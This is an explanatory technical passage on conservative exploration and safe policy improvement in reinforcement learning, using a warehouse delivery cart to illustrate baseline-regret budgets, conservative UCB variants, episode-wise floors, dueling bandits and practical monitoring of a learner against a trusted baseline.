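A cautious test gives up much of the possible gain when the scoring model is good. With a better scoring model, the same Qwen model could have gained 3.1 percentage points of accuracy. The importance-weighted test, which had the best safety record, achieved only 0.4 points of that gain, while the doubly robust test achieved 2.2. "Harm" in these results means answering fewer questions correctly than the model would alone. It doesn't measure whether answers are dangerous.

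### Testing for harm as well as return

Every test described so far has the same gap. Given enough data, the hurried cart from the first section would pass any of them because it earns more than the baseline, even though it occasionally hits something.

The operators can test the safety cost in the same way, by weighting the logged costs and checking that an upper confidence bound is below the limit. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) records a loss with each reward while the safe policy runs, and sets aside part of these data to calibrate the improved policy to a chosen risk level.

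A good baseline causes almost no harm, so its logs contain few harmful events to learn from. If none of 60,000 logged trips had a collision, the weighted estimate of the new policy's collision rate is zero, but Hoeffding's upper bound is still 5% of trips. The operators can get a tighter bound by counting trips directly. About 6,000 of those trips used the side aisle, so with 95% confidence the collision rate there is below 0.05%. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 would take 300,000 collision-free logged trips.

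Galesloot and colleagues add a shield, which removes dangerous actions before SPIBB starts optimising. The engineers must list the unsafe states and the target states, and specify which transitions are possible. The program then uses the logs to calculate an interval for each transition probability. In the experiments, the intervals are wide enough that, with 90% confidence, they all hold at once. In a model with 1,000 transitions, a probability estimated from 100 tries has a margin of about 22 percentage points, and one estimated from 10,000 tries about 2.

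The program assumes the worst values within these intervals and computes the chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state. It bans every action after which even the safest choice of later actions would fail with more than a set probability. The shield also applies to the baseline, so SPIBB no longer copies the baseline's dangerous actions.

In tests on four simulated tasks, with 1,000 runs each, the shield helped most when data were scarce. In the largest task, a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies trained on little data avoided the holes but also failed to reach the goal.

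The permitted failure probability was 20% in three of the four tasks, which is far too high for a cart among people. The shield also evaluates each action without counting the risks already taken, so if a policy keeps choosing barely permitted actions, its failure probability over a whole episode can exceed the threshold.

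## Tracking the learner against the baseline during learning

Testing on logged data ends when the operators let the new policy control the system. The policy then produces its own results and may keep changing as it learns. The operators have to decide how far its performance may fall below the baseline's while it learns, and how to detect when it falls behind.

### Regret, baseline regret and the budget

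Treat each hour of the cart's work as one round, in which a program picks one of several complete driving policies. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the one-armed bandits in casinos, and each option is an arm. Let μ₀ be the baseline's expected reward per round (50 deliveries), μ* that of the best option (60), and μ(s) that of the policy chosen in round s. After t rounds,

regret = μ*t − Σₛ μ(s),

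baseline regret = μ₀t − Σₛ μ(s).

A learner that averages 51 deliveries an hour over 100 hours has a regret of 900 and a baseline regret of −100. Always running the baseline gives a regret of 1,000 and a baseline regret of zero. Both definitions use expected rewards, so a lucky hour doesn't change either value.

Ordinary bandit algorithms keep regret low in the long run but may lose a lot at the start. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to improve its website but can't afford to be more than 10% short of its usual revenue at any point. Their conservative constraint is

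Σₛ μ(s) ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t in every round t.

In other words, baseline regret may never exceed αμ₀t. With α = 0.1, the cart's total has to stay at or above 45 deliveries for every hour worked so far. The budget is the current margin,

Z = Σₛ μ(s) − (1 − α)μ₀t.

Running the baseline for an hour adds 5 deliveries to the budget, running a policy that makes 58 deliveries an hour adds 13, and an hour with no deliveries subtracts 45.

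### Conservative UCB

UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". An ordinary UCB algorithm calculates a confidence interval for each arm's reward and picks the arm with the highest upper end. Such an arm is either good or poorly known, so there is something to gain from trying it. Conservative UCB adds a check before each round:

1. For every policy, calculate an interval that probably contains its expected reward. The baseline has run for years, so its reward counts as known.
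2. Propose the policy with the highest upper end.
3. Add up the lower ends for all the rounds so far, add the lower end for the proposed policy, and subtract (1 − α)μ₀t.
4. If the result is at least zero, run the proposed policy. Otherwise run the baseline for this round.

At first nobody knows how well the cart's new policy performs, so the lower end of its estimated deliveries is zero. After nine hours on the baseline, the cart has made 450 deliveries, which is the floor for ten hours. The cart can therefore run the new policy in the tenth hour and still meet the floor, even if it delivers nothing in that hour.

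The next decision depends on how that hour went. Suppose hourly deliveries again vary with a standard deviation of 8. The simplest interval that Wu and colleagues offer extends

√(2 ln(Ks³/δ) / s)

standard deviations to either side of the average, where K is the number of alternatives to the baseline and s is how often the policy has run. For one alternative, one hour and δ = 5%, this comes to 19.6 deliveries. If the new policy made 54, its lower end is 34.4. Two such hours and nine baseline hours guarantee about 519 deliveries, more than the 495 needed for eleven hours, so the new policy may go on. If it made only 35, its lower end is 15.4, and the program needs three more baseline hours before the next try.

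The program recalculates the lower ends of the intervals in every round and applies them to past hours too. If the 54 was a fluke, later results lower the estimate and the budget shrinks. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true values, and when they do, the program never breaks the constraint.

### What the constraint costs

A simpler plan is to build up the budget first and explore later. Wu and colleagues analyse a version called BudgetFirst, which runs the baseline until the budget covers the worst regret that an ordinary UCB algorithm could build up by the end. Suppose that worst case is 2,000 deliveries over a year. If the budget grows by 5 deliveries an hour, building it up takes 400 hours, and in each of those hours the baseline makes 10 fewer deliveries than the best policy would. The plan therefore loses 4,000 deliveries before learning starts. A longer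 horizon increases this loss because the budget has to cover more possible regret.

Conservative UCB pays much less. Over n rounds its regret is at most of the order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB. The second is the price of the constraint. Each alternative needs a limited number of trials before its interval shows whether it is any good, so exploration can take only a limited amount out of the budget. The baseline puts back αμ₀ per round, so the number of baseline rounds is at most that amount divided by αμ₀. BudgetFirst's penalty multiplies the learner's regret by a factor of order 1/(αμ₀), while this one is added to it and soon becomes small by comparison.

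The penalty can be even smaller. If the baseline is nearly optimal, running it gives up little reward, and if most alternatives are clearly bad, the program drops them quickly.

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Wu and colleagues prove that, unless μ₀ is very close to the lowest or highest possible reward, every algorithm that meets the constraint has expected regret of at least the larger of about K/(51αμ₀) and √(Kn)/7 on at least one problem. This matches the upper bound except for constants and the logarithmic factor. The lower bound holds even if the algorithm has to meet the constraint only in the last round.

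The 2016 paper also reports a simulation with a baseline reward of 0.5 per round, one better arm at 0.6 and three worse arms at 0.4. With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB's average regret eventually came close to that of ordinary UCB. A version that had to learn the baseline's reward did only slightly worse. Unbalanced MOSS, an earlier algorithm, also had low regret, but it is designed to meet the constraint only at the end and violated it in the early rounds.

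These results assume that each arm's expected reward stays the same over time. If the other arms' rewards can change arbitrarily while the baseline's stays fixed, the proved bound on the penalty grows with 1/(αμ₀)² instead of 1/(αμ₀). Wu and colleagues leave open whether this larger penalty is unavoidable.

### Loose bounds cost more than the constraint itself

Some hours are harder than others for both the learner and the baseline. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) let the expected reward depend on features of the round, such as the number of orders and how far apart they are. Their algorithm, CLUCB, compares the learner's total reward with what the baseline would have received in the same rounds. They prove that the number of rounds in which CLUCB uses the baseline stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the horizon.

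In practice both algorithms run the baseline for much longer than they need to. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of Conservative UCB that could look up the true rewards when it checked the constraint. This version had almost the same regret as ordinary UCB. The constraint therefore added very little regret in that test, and the large increase in regret under standard Conservative UCB came from the algorithm's pessimism about whether it was meeting the constraint.

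The improved algorithm, CLUCB2, uses a less conservative estimate of past performance. Suppose the cart has tried ten policies for ten hours each. Conservative UCB uses the lower end of each policy's confidence interval separately, which at δ = 5% subtracts about 1,250 deliveries from the observed total. CLUCB2 uses one bound on the whole total, which subtracts only about 410, because luck is very unlikely to have inflated all ten policies' results at once.

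CLUCB2 also chooses among more arms. If the most promising arm fails the check, it runs the most promising arm that passes, and uses the baseline only if no passing arm looks at least as good. In a simulation with ten arms, the better bound alone cut regret by 43%, the wider choice of arms alone by 12%, and the two together by more than 51%. Garcelon and colleagues reported these figures for the problem, out of 70 random ones, where CLUCB2's advantage was smallest.

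A manager who checks the total only once a week gives the learner more room, because the baseline hours left before the next check can make up for earlier losses. In a 40-hour week that starts with an empty budget, the cart could spend the first four hours on a policy that delivers nothing, fall 180 below the floor, and make up exactly 180 by following the baseline for the remaining 36 hours. But if the manager may check at any time without warning, the constraint must again hold in every round.

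### When one hour affects the next

Each round of a bandit problem starts afresh, but a cart's earlier actions affect what it can do later. Suppose the learner drives for an hour without stopping to charge and leaves the battery almost empty. The baseline takes over, spends two hours at the charger and delivers nothing, so the budget falls by 90 even though the trusted policy is in control. Running the baseline from the start would never have led to an empty battery.

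This is the main difficulty in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020), which considers four ways to state the constraint. Each compares a total for the learner with 1 − α times the same total for the baseline.

| Total to compare | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Long-run average reward of each policy used | Says little about a short run from the present state |
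| Rewards actually received | Bad luck can break the constraint even if the learner is optimal |
| Expected reward, averaged over everything the learning algorithm might have done | The operators see only one run, so they can't estimate it |
| Expected reward of the particular sequence of policies that the algorithm chose | A program can check it from data |

The policy that empties the battery could satisfy the first condition if its long-run average were high enough. The second condition could be repaired by allowing for chance, but the allowance would have to grow as √t. The third describes the problem correctly, and one could try to estimate it by replaying the whole learning process in a simulator built from the data, but the simulator's errors would add up over time. That leaves the fourth, which takes the policies as given and uses their expected return from the original starting state.

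CUCRL2, the algorithm built on the fourth condition, works in phases:

1. Estimate the chances of each next state and the rewards, with confidence intervals.
2. Find the policy with the highest long-run average reward in any model that fits the intervals.
3. For this policy and each earlier one, calculate the lowest average reward that the data allow, and subtract an allowance for starting in an unfavourable state.
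4. If the total still satisfies the constraint, run the new policy for a phase. Otherwise run the baseline for a phase.

A policy has to run for a while before its performance is clear, so the program can't switch policies at every step. It also needs a limit on each phase's length before the phase starts, so CUCRL2 lets each phase be at most one step longer than the last. Data from baseline phases also improve the model.

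CUCRL2's regret grows as √T over T steps, like that of the unconstrained algorithm UCRL2. But the proven upper bound on its number of baseline steps also grows as √T, whereas in bandits it is constant or logarithmic. When a task is split into episodes that all begin in the same state, a related algorithm needs only a logarithmic number of baseline episodes. Charging the cart fully before every shift would bring its task closer to this case.

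The proof assumes that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other. This allows for recoverable failures, such as an empty battery, but excludes permanent ones, such as a wrecked cart.

The experiment used a small inventory problem in which a manager decides each month how much stock to order. The baseline earned 0.565 a month on average and the best policy 0.603. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 met the constraint at every tested α, while UCRL2 broke it for much of the first 15,000 steps, most often when α was small. CUCRL2 followed the baseline closely at first, then mixed in trial policies, and finally behaved like UCRL2.

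Neural-network learners have no short table of states with reliable intervals. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) checks the budget by estimating each policy's return from stored trajectories. One version uses the average estimate of five networks minus a multiple of their disagreement. This estimate was still too optimistic on two simulated running and hopping robots. The learner stayed above the floor most of the time, but the team had to tighten the constraint to keep it there throughout. Each test had only three runs.

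### A floor for every episode

A cumulative constraint lets the learner perform worse than the baseline for a long stretch if it has followed the baseline for long enough beforehand. After 90 hours of the baseline, the cart is allowed a shortfall of 450 deliveries and could deliver nothing for ten hours in a row. This is unacceptable in a warehouse with lorries leaving every hour, even if average performance meets the constraint.

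Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, instead require the expected return to reach a fixed floor γ in every episode, so high returns in earlier episodes cannot offset a later shortfall. The learner must either share each episode with the baseline or let a random draw decide which of them runs it.

Suppose the floor is 45, the baseline makes 50, and the learner's lower bound is 30. The paper's first algorithm, StepMix, starts the hour with the baseline and switches to the learner at a point where the hour's lower bound still reaches the floor. If deliveries come in evenly, the learner gets the last 15 minutes, for 37.5 + 7.5 = 45 deliveries. The exact switching point may fall between two steps, and the program then randomises in that one step. The other algorithm, EpsMix, draws one policy at the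 start and keeps it for the whole episode. The learner gets the hour with probability 25%, since

0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 50 = 45.

EpsMix meets the floor only on average over the draw. In the hours when the draw selects the learner, the expected value may be as low as 30, so EpsMix wouldn't suit the hourly lorries.

As the lower bound rises, both algorithms give the learner more time. Their long-run regret is of the same order as without a constraint, plus a term that grows as 1/κ² when κ, the margin between the baseline and the floor, shrinks. Raising the cart's floor from 45 to 47.5 halves κ and can quadruple this term. Li and colleagues find it close to a known lower bound for the weaker, cumulative constraint.

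The analysis also covers a baseline learned from recordings, such as a clone. The number of recorded episodes the proof requires then grows as the inverse square of the demonstrator's margin above the floor, so a demonstrator barely above it must supply far more recordings than one well above it. In simulations of a random problem with five states, five actions and three steps per episode, neither algorithm fell below the floor, while an unconstrained one did in early episodes. Replacing the given baseline with one learned from 5,000 or 8,000 recorded episodes made little difference.

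### When people only say which option they prefer

A company improving a search engine or a chatbot often learns only which of two results a user prefers, without getting a numerical reward. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, October 2026) adapts the conservative constraint to this kind of feedback.

An item's score is its chance of being preferred to the best item available. The best item scores 50% because it is compared with itself. Each round displays two items, and the better one's score is added to a running total. After every round, this total must be at least 1 − α times the baseline's total. If the baseline always scores 40% and α is 5%, the better item must average at least 38%.

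CLUCB's safety check doesn't carry over to learning from comparisons, which show that one answer is a little more useful than another but not whether both are excellent or both are poor. A lower bound on total usefulness can therefore stay loose however many comparisons the program collects, and the program may keep falling back on the baseline. Deb and colleagues construct a problem in which this makes regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their own check uses only the differences in usefulness between answers.

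The fallback also needs to change. In an ordinary bandit, the program falls back on running the baseline. The new algorithms instead show the baseline next to another item, because if they showed it next to itself, each copy would win half the time whatever its quality, and the program would learn nothing when it already knows too little. The version with linear scores picks the promising item whose comparison with the baseline is most uncertain. The constraint counts only the better of the two items, so any pair that includes the baseline is safe in this sense, although the user may see one bad answer.

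Each experiment ran for 10,000 rounds on 50 simulated problems. The safety ratio, which is the displayed items' total divided by the baseline's total, must stay above 1 − α.

| Test | Method | Required ratio | Lowest ratio reported | Regret, unconstrained = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear scores | Unconstrained | 0.95 | 0.839 | 1 |
| Linear scores | Conservative | 0.95 | 0.991 | 1.39 |
| Linear scores | Baseline only | 0.95 | 1 | about 4.9 |
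| General scores | Unconstrained | 0.98 | 0.862 | 1 |
| General scores | Conservative | 0.98 | 1.014 | 2.69 |
| General scores | Baseline only | 0.98 | 1 | about 6.6 |

The unconstrained learners were below the required ratio for only about the first 100 and 190 rounds of the two tests. Operators have to decide whether protecting those early users is worth 39% or 169% more regret over the whole run. Never learning produces by far the most regret in both tests. In the second test, the conservative method never got near its limit, so it was probably more cautious than it had to be. Deb and colleagues tuned the width of the confidence intervals for these tests beyond what the theory covers, so the measured ratios are not guaranteed.

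### JIRL: measuring each step's shortfall

*A Joint Imitation-Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reduced Baseline Regret* (Dey, Pendurkar and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter kind of baseline regret. It adds up the amounts by which the learner's reward falls short of the baseline's at each time step and ignores the steps at which the learner does better. If the baseline makes 50 deliveries an hour and the cart makes 48 in one hour and 60 in the next, the cart's ordinary baseline regret is −8. Its stricter regret is 2 if each hour counts as one time step.

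In the JIRL method, the baseline proposes an action at every step. The learner may act if its uncertainty is fairly low and its chosen action is close to the baseline's. The test covers several recent steps, because small deviations in steering can gradually take a car off the road. When the baseline acts instead, the program also trains the learner on an invented step in which the learner's action received a lower reward. This pulls the learner towards the baseline early on. As its uncertainty falls, the learner gets control more often and may move away from the baseline again.

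For the comparison in the next table, training with TRPO or PPO started from a clone of the baseline. Both are standard algorithms that limit the size of each update. The figures are total shortfalls during training, averaged over five runs.

| Task | JIRL | Better of TRPO and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | 3,467 | 37,290 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 2,863 | 60,744 |
| Two-legged walking | 16,814 | 33,039 |

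Depending on the task, JIRL's shortfall was 8 to 400 times smaller than that of plain SAC, the learning algorithm it uses. On a physical model car, 45 minutes of training cut the average lap time from 13.5 to 9.4 seconds. In a driving simulator, JIRL did not beat the baseline, which was already very good.

JIRL has no budget and no guarantee. On the walking task, almost 99% of the shortfall came after the learner had taken full control. Dey and colleagues could have reduced this shortfall with a stricter test, but learning would have been much slower. How closely the learner's actions match the baseline's is a rough substitute for knowing how much reward the learner will earn.

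### What to log and what to compare

For each step, the operators should store the state, the action, the reward, the safety cost and which policy acted. They should also store the learner's version and the probability it gave to the action, because they can't re-evaluate an old policy once they have overwritten it. The method of Daoudi and colleagues depends on keeping past trajectories and querying past policies. Logging the actions proposed by the policy that didn't act, as in shadow mode, shows where the two policies disagree. Records of the conditions, such as wet floors or unusually long order lists, help explain differences later.

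Comparing the learner with the baseline's historical average is simple but risky. Suppose the baseline averaged 50 deliveries an hour in the spring and the learner must reach 90% of that, or 45. If December's orders are so easy that the baseline would make 56 deliveries an hour, the floor should be 50.4, but a learner that makes only 47 an hour still passes the old test. If the orders are hard and the baseline would make only 44, a learner that matches it fails a test it ought to pass.

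It is safer to keep running both and assign shifts at random. Out of 1,000 hours, the baseline might get 100. With a standard deviation of 8 and independent hours, the measured difference then has a standard error of

8 × √(1/900 + 1/100) ≈ 0.84 deliveries an hour.

An equal split would reduce it to 0.51. But if the learner really makes 5 more deliveries an hour, the equal split loses 2,500 deliveries, while the smaller share loses only 500. Carts working at the same time can also distort the comparison, for instance if the learner's cart blocks an aisle and slows the other one down. Alternating whole shifts avoids most of this, but the comparison is then between different shifts.

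These continuing baseline shifts also show when the old figure is out of date. An average over the last 100 baseline hours has a standard error of 0.8. Averaging over a longer window is more precise but takes longer to reflect a change. The operators should calculate the floor from the upper end of the baseline's confidence interval, as the algorithms for an unknown baseline do, because underestimating the baseline makes the learner look safer than it is.

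If both policies act in one episode, its result reflects their combination. Crediting each policy with the deliveries made while it was driving would count the two hours at the charger against the baseline, even though the learner had emptied the battery. The operators can compare the combined system with episodes driven by the baseline alone. To find out how the learner would perform without help, they need episodes that it drives alone, and these must first meet the handover conditions for safety. Results are easier to attribute with EpsMix than with StepMix because only one policy drives in each episode.

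### Looking at the results every week

As with tests on logged data, an ordinary 95% interval is valid for only one check. If the two policies are equally good and someone checks the difference at ten evenly spaced times, there is about a 19% chance that at least one check shows a "significant" difference.

One remedy is to divide the permitted error among all future looks. Look number k can use an error rate of

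δ / (k(k + 1)),

because these rates add up to δ however many looks there are. Suppose the operators check the learner's average every 40 hours. At the tenth look, after 400 hours, the margin by the same kind of bound is about 1.6 deliveries an hour instead of 1.0. In return they can look every week for years and stop whenever the answer is clear. The interval in Conservative UCB has the factor s³ for the same reason.

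After a long period of good performance, a cumulative budget can take too long to reveal a failure. A learner that has made 58 deliveries an hour for 1,000 hours has a budget of 13,000 deliveries. If a software update then broke it completely, it could deliver nothing for 288 hours before violating the constraint. The operators should therefore also set a floor for recent performance, say over the last 40 hours, and act when either test fails. The safety cost has its own limit throughout.

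### When to replace the baseline

Once the learner's lower bound has stayed above the baseline's upper bound under all the usual conditions, the operators can freeze that version of the learner and use it as the new standard for comparison. They should freeze it because a standard that keeps learning can get worse without anyone noticing.

Operators should promote a policy to baseline only if it beats the current baseline. Meeting the conservative constraint is not enough, because with α = 0.1 a policy can pass while making 10% fewer deliveries than the baseline. After five such promotions in a row, the baseline's delivery rate would fall to 0.9⁵, or 59%, of its original level, which is fewer than 30 deliveries an hour. Running the original baseline for an occasional shift would reveal a slow decline.

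The old baseline may still be the better fallback, because a high delivery rate doesn't show that a policy can take over safely.

A baseline needs rebuilding when its assumptions no longer hold, even if its deliveries look normal. New tyres or a heavier load change the braking figure in a rule module, and a cloned baseline may need new recordings after the warehouse moves its shelves. Until the engineers have repeated the proof or the test shifts, the learner shouldn't rely on the baseline to rescue it.
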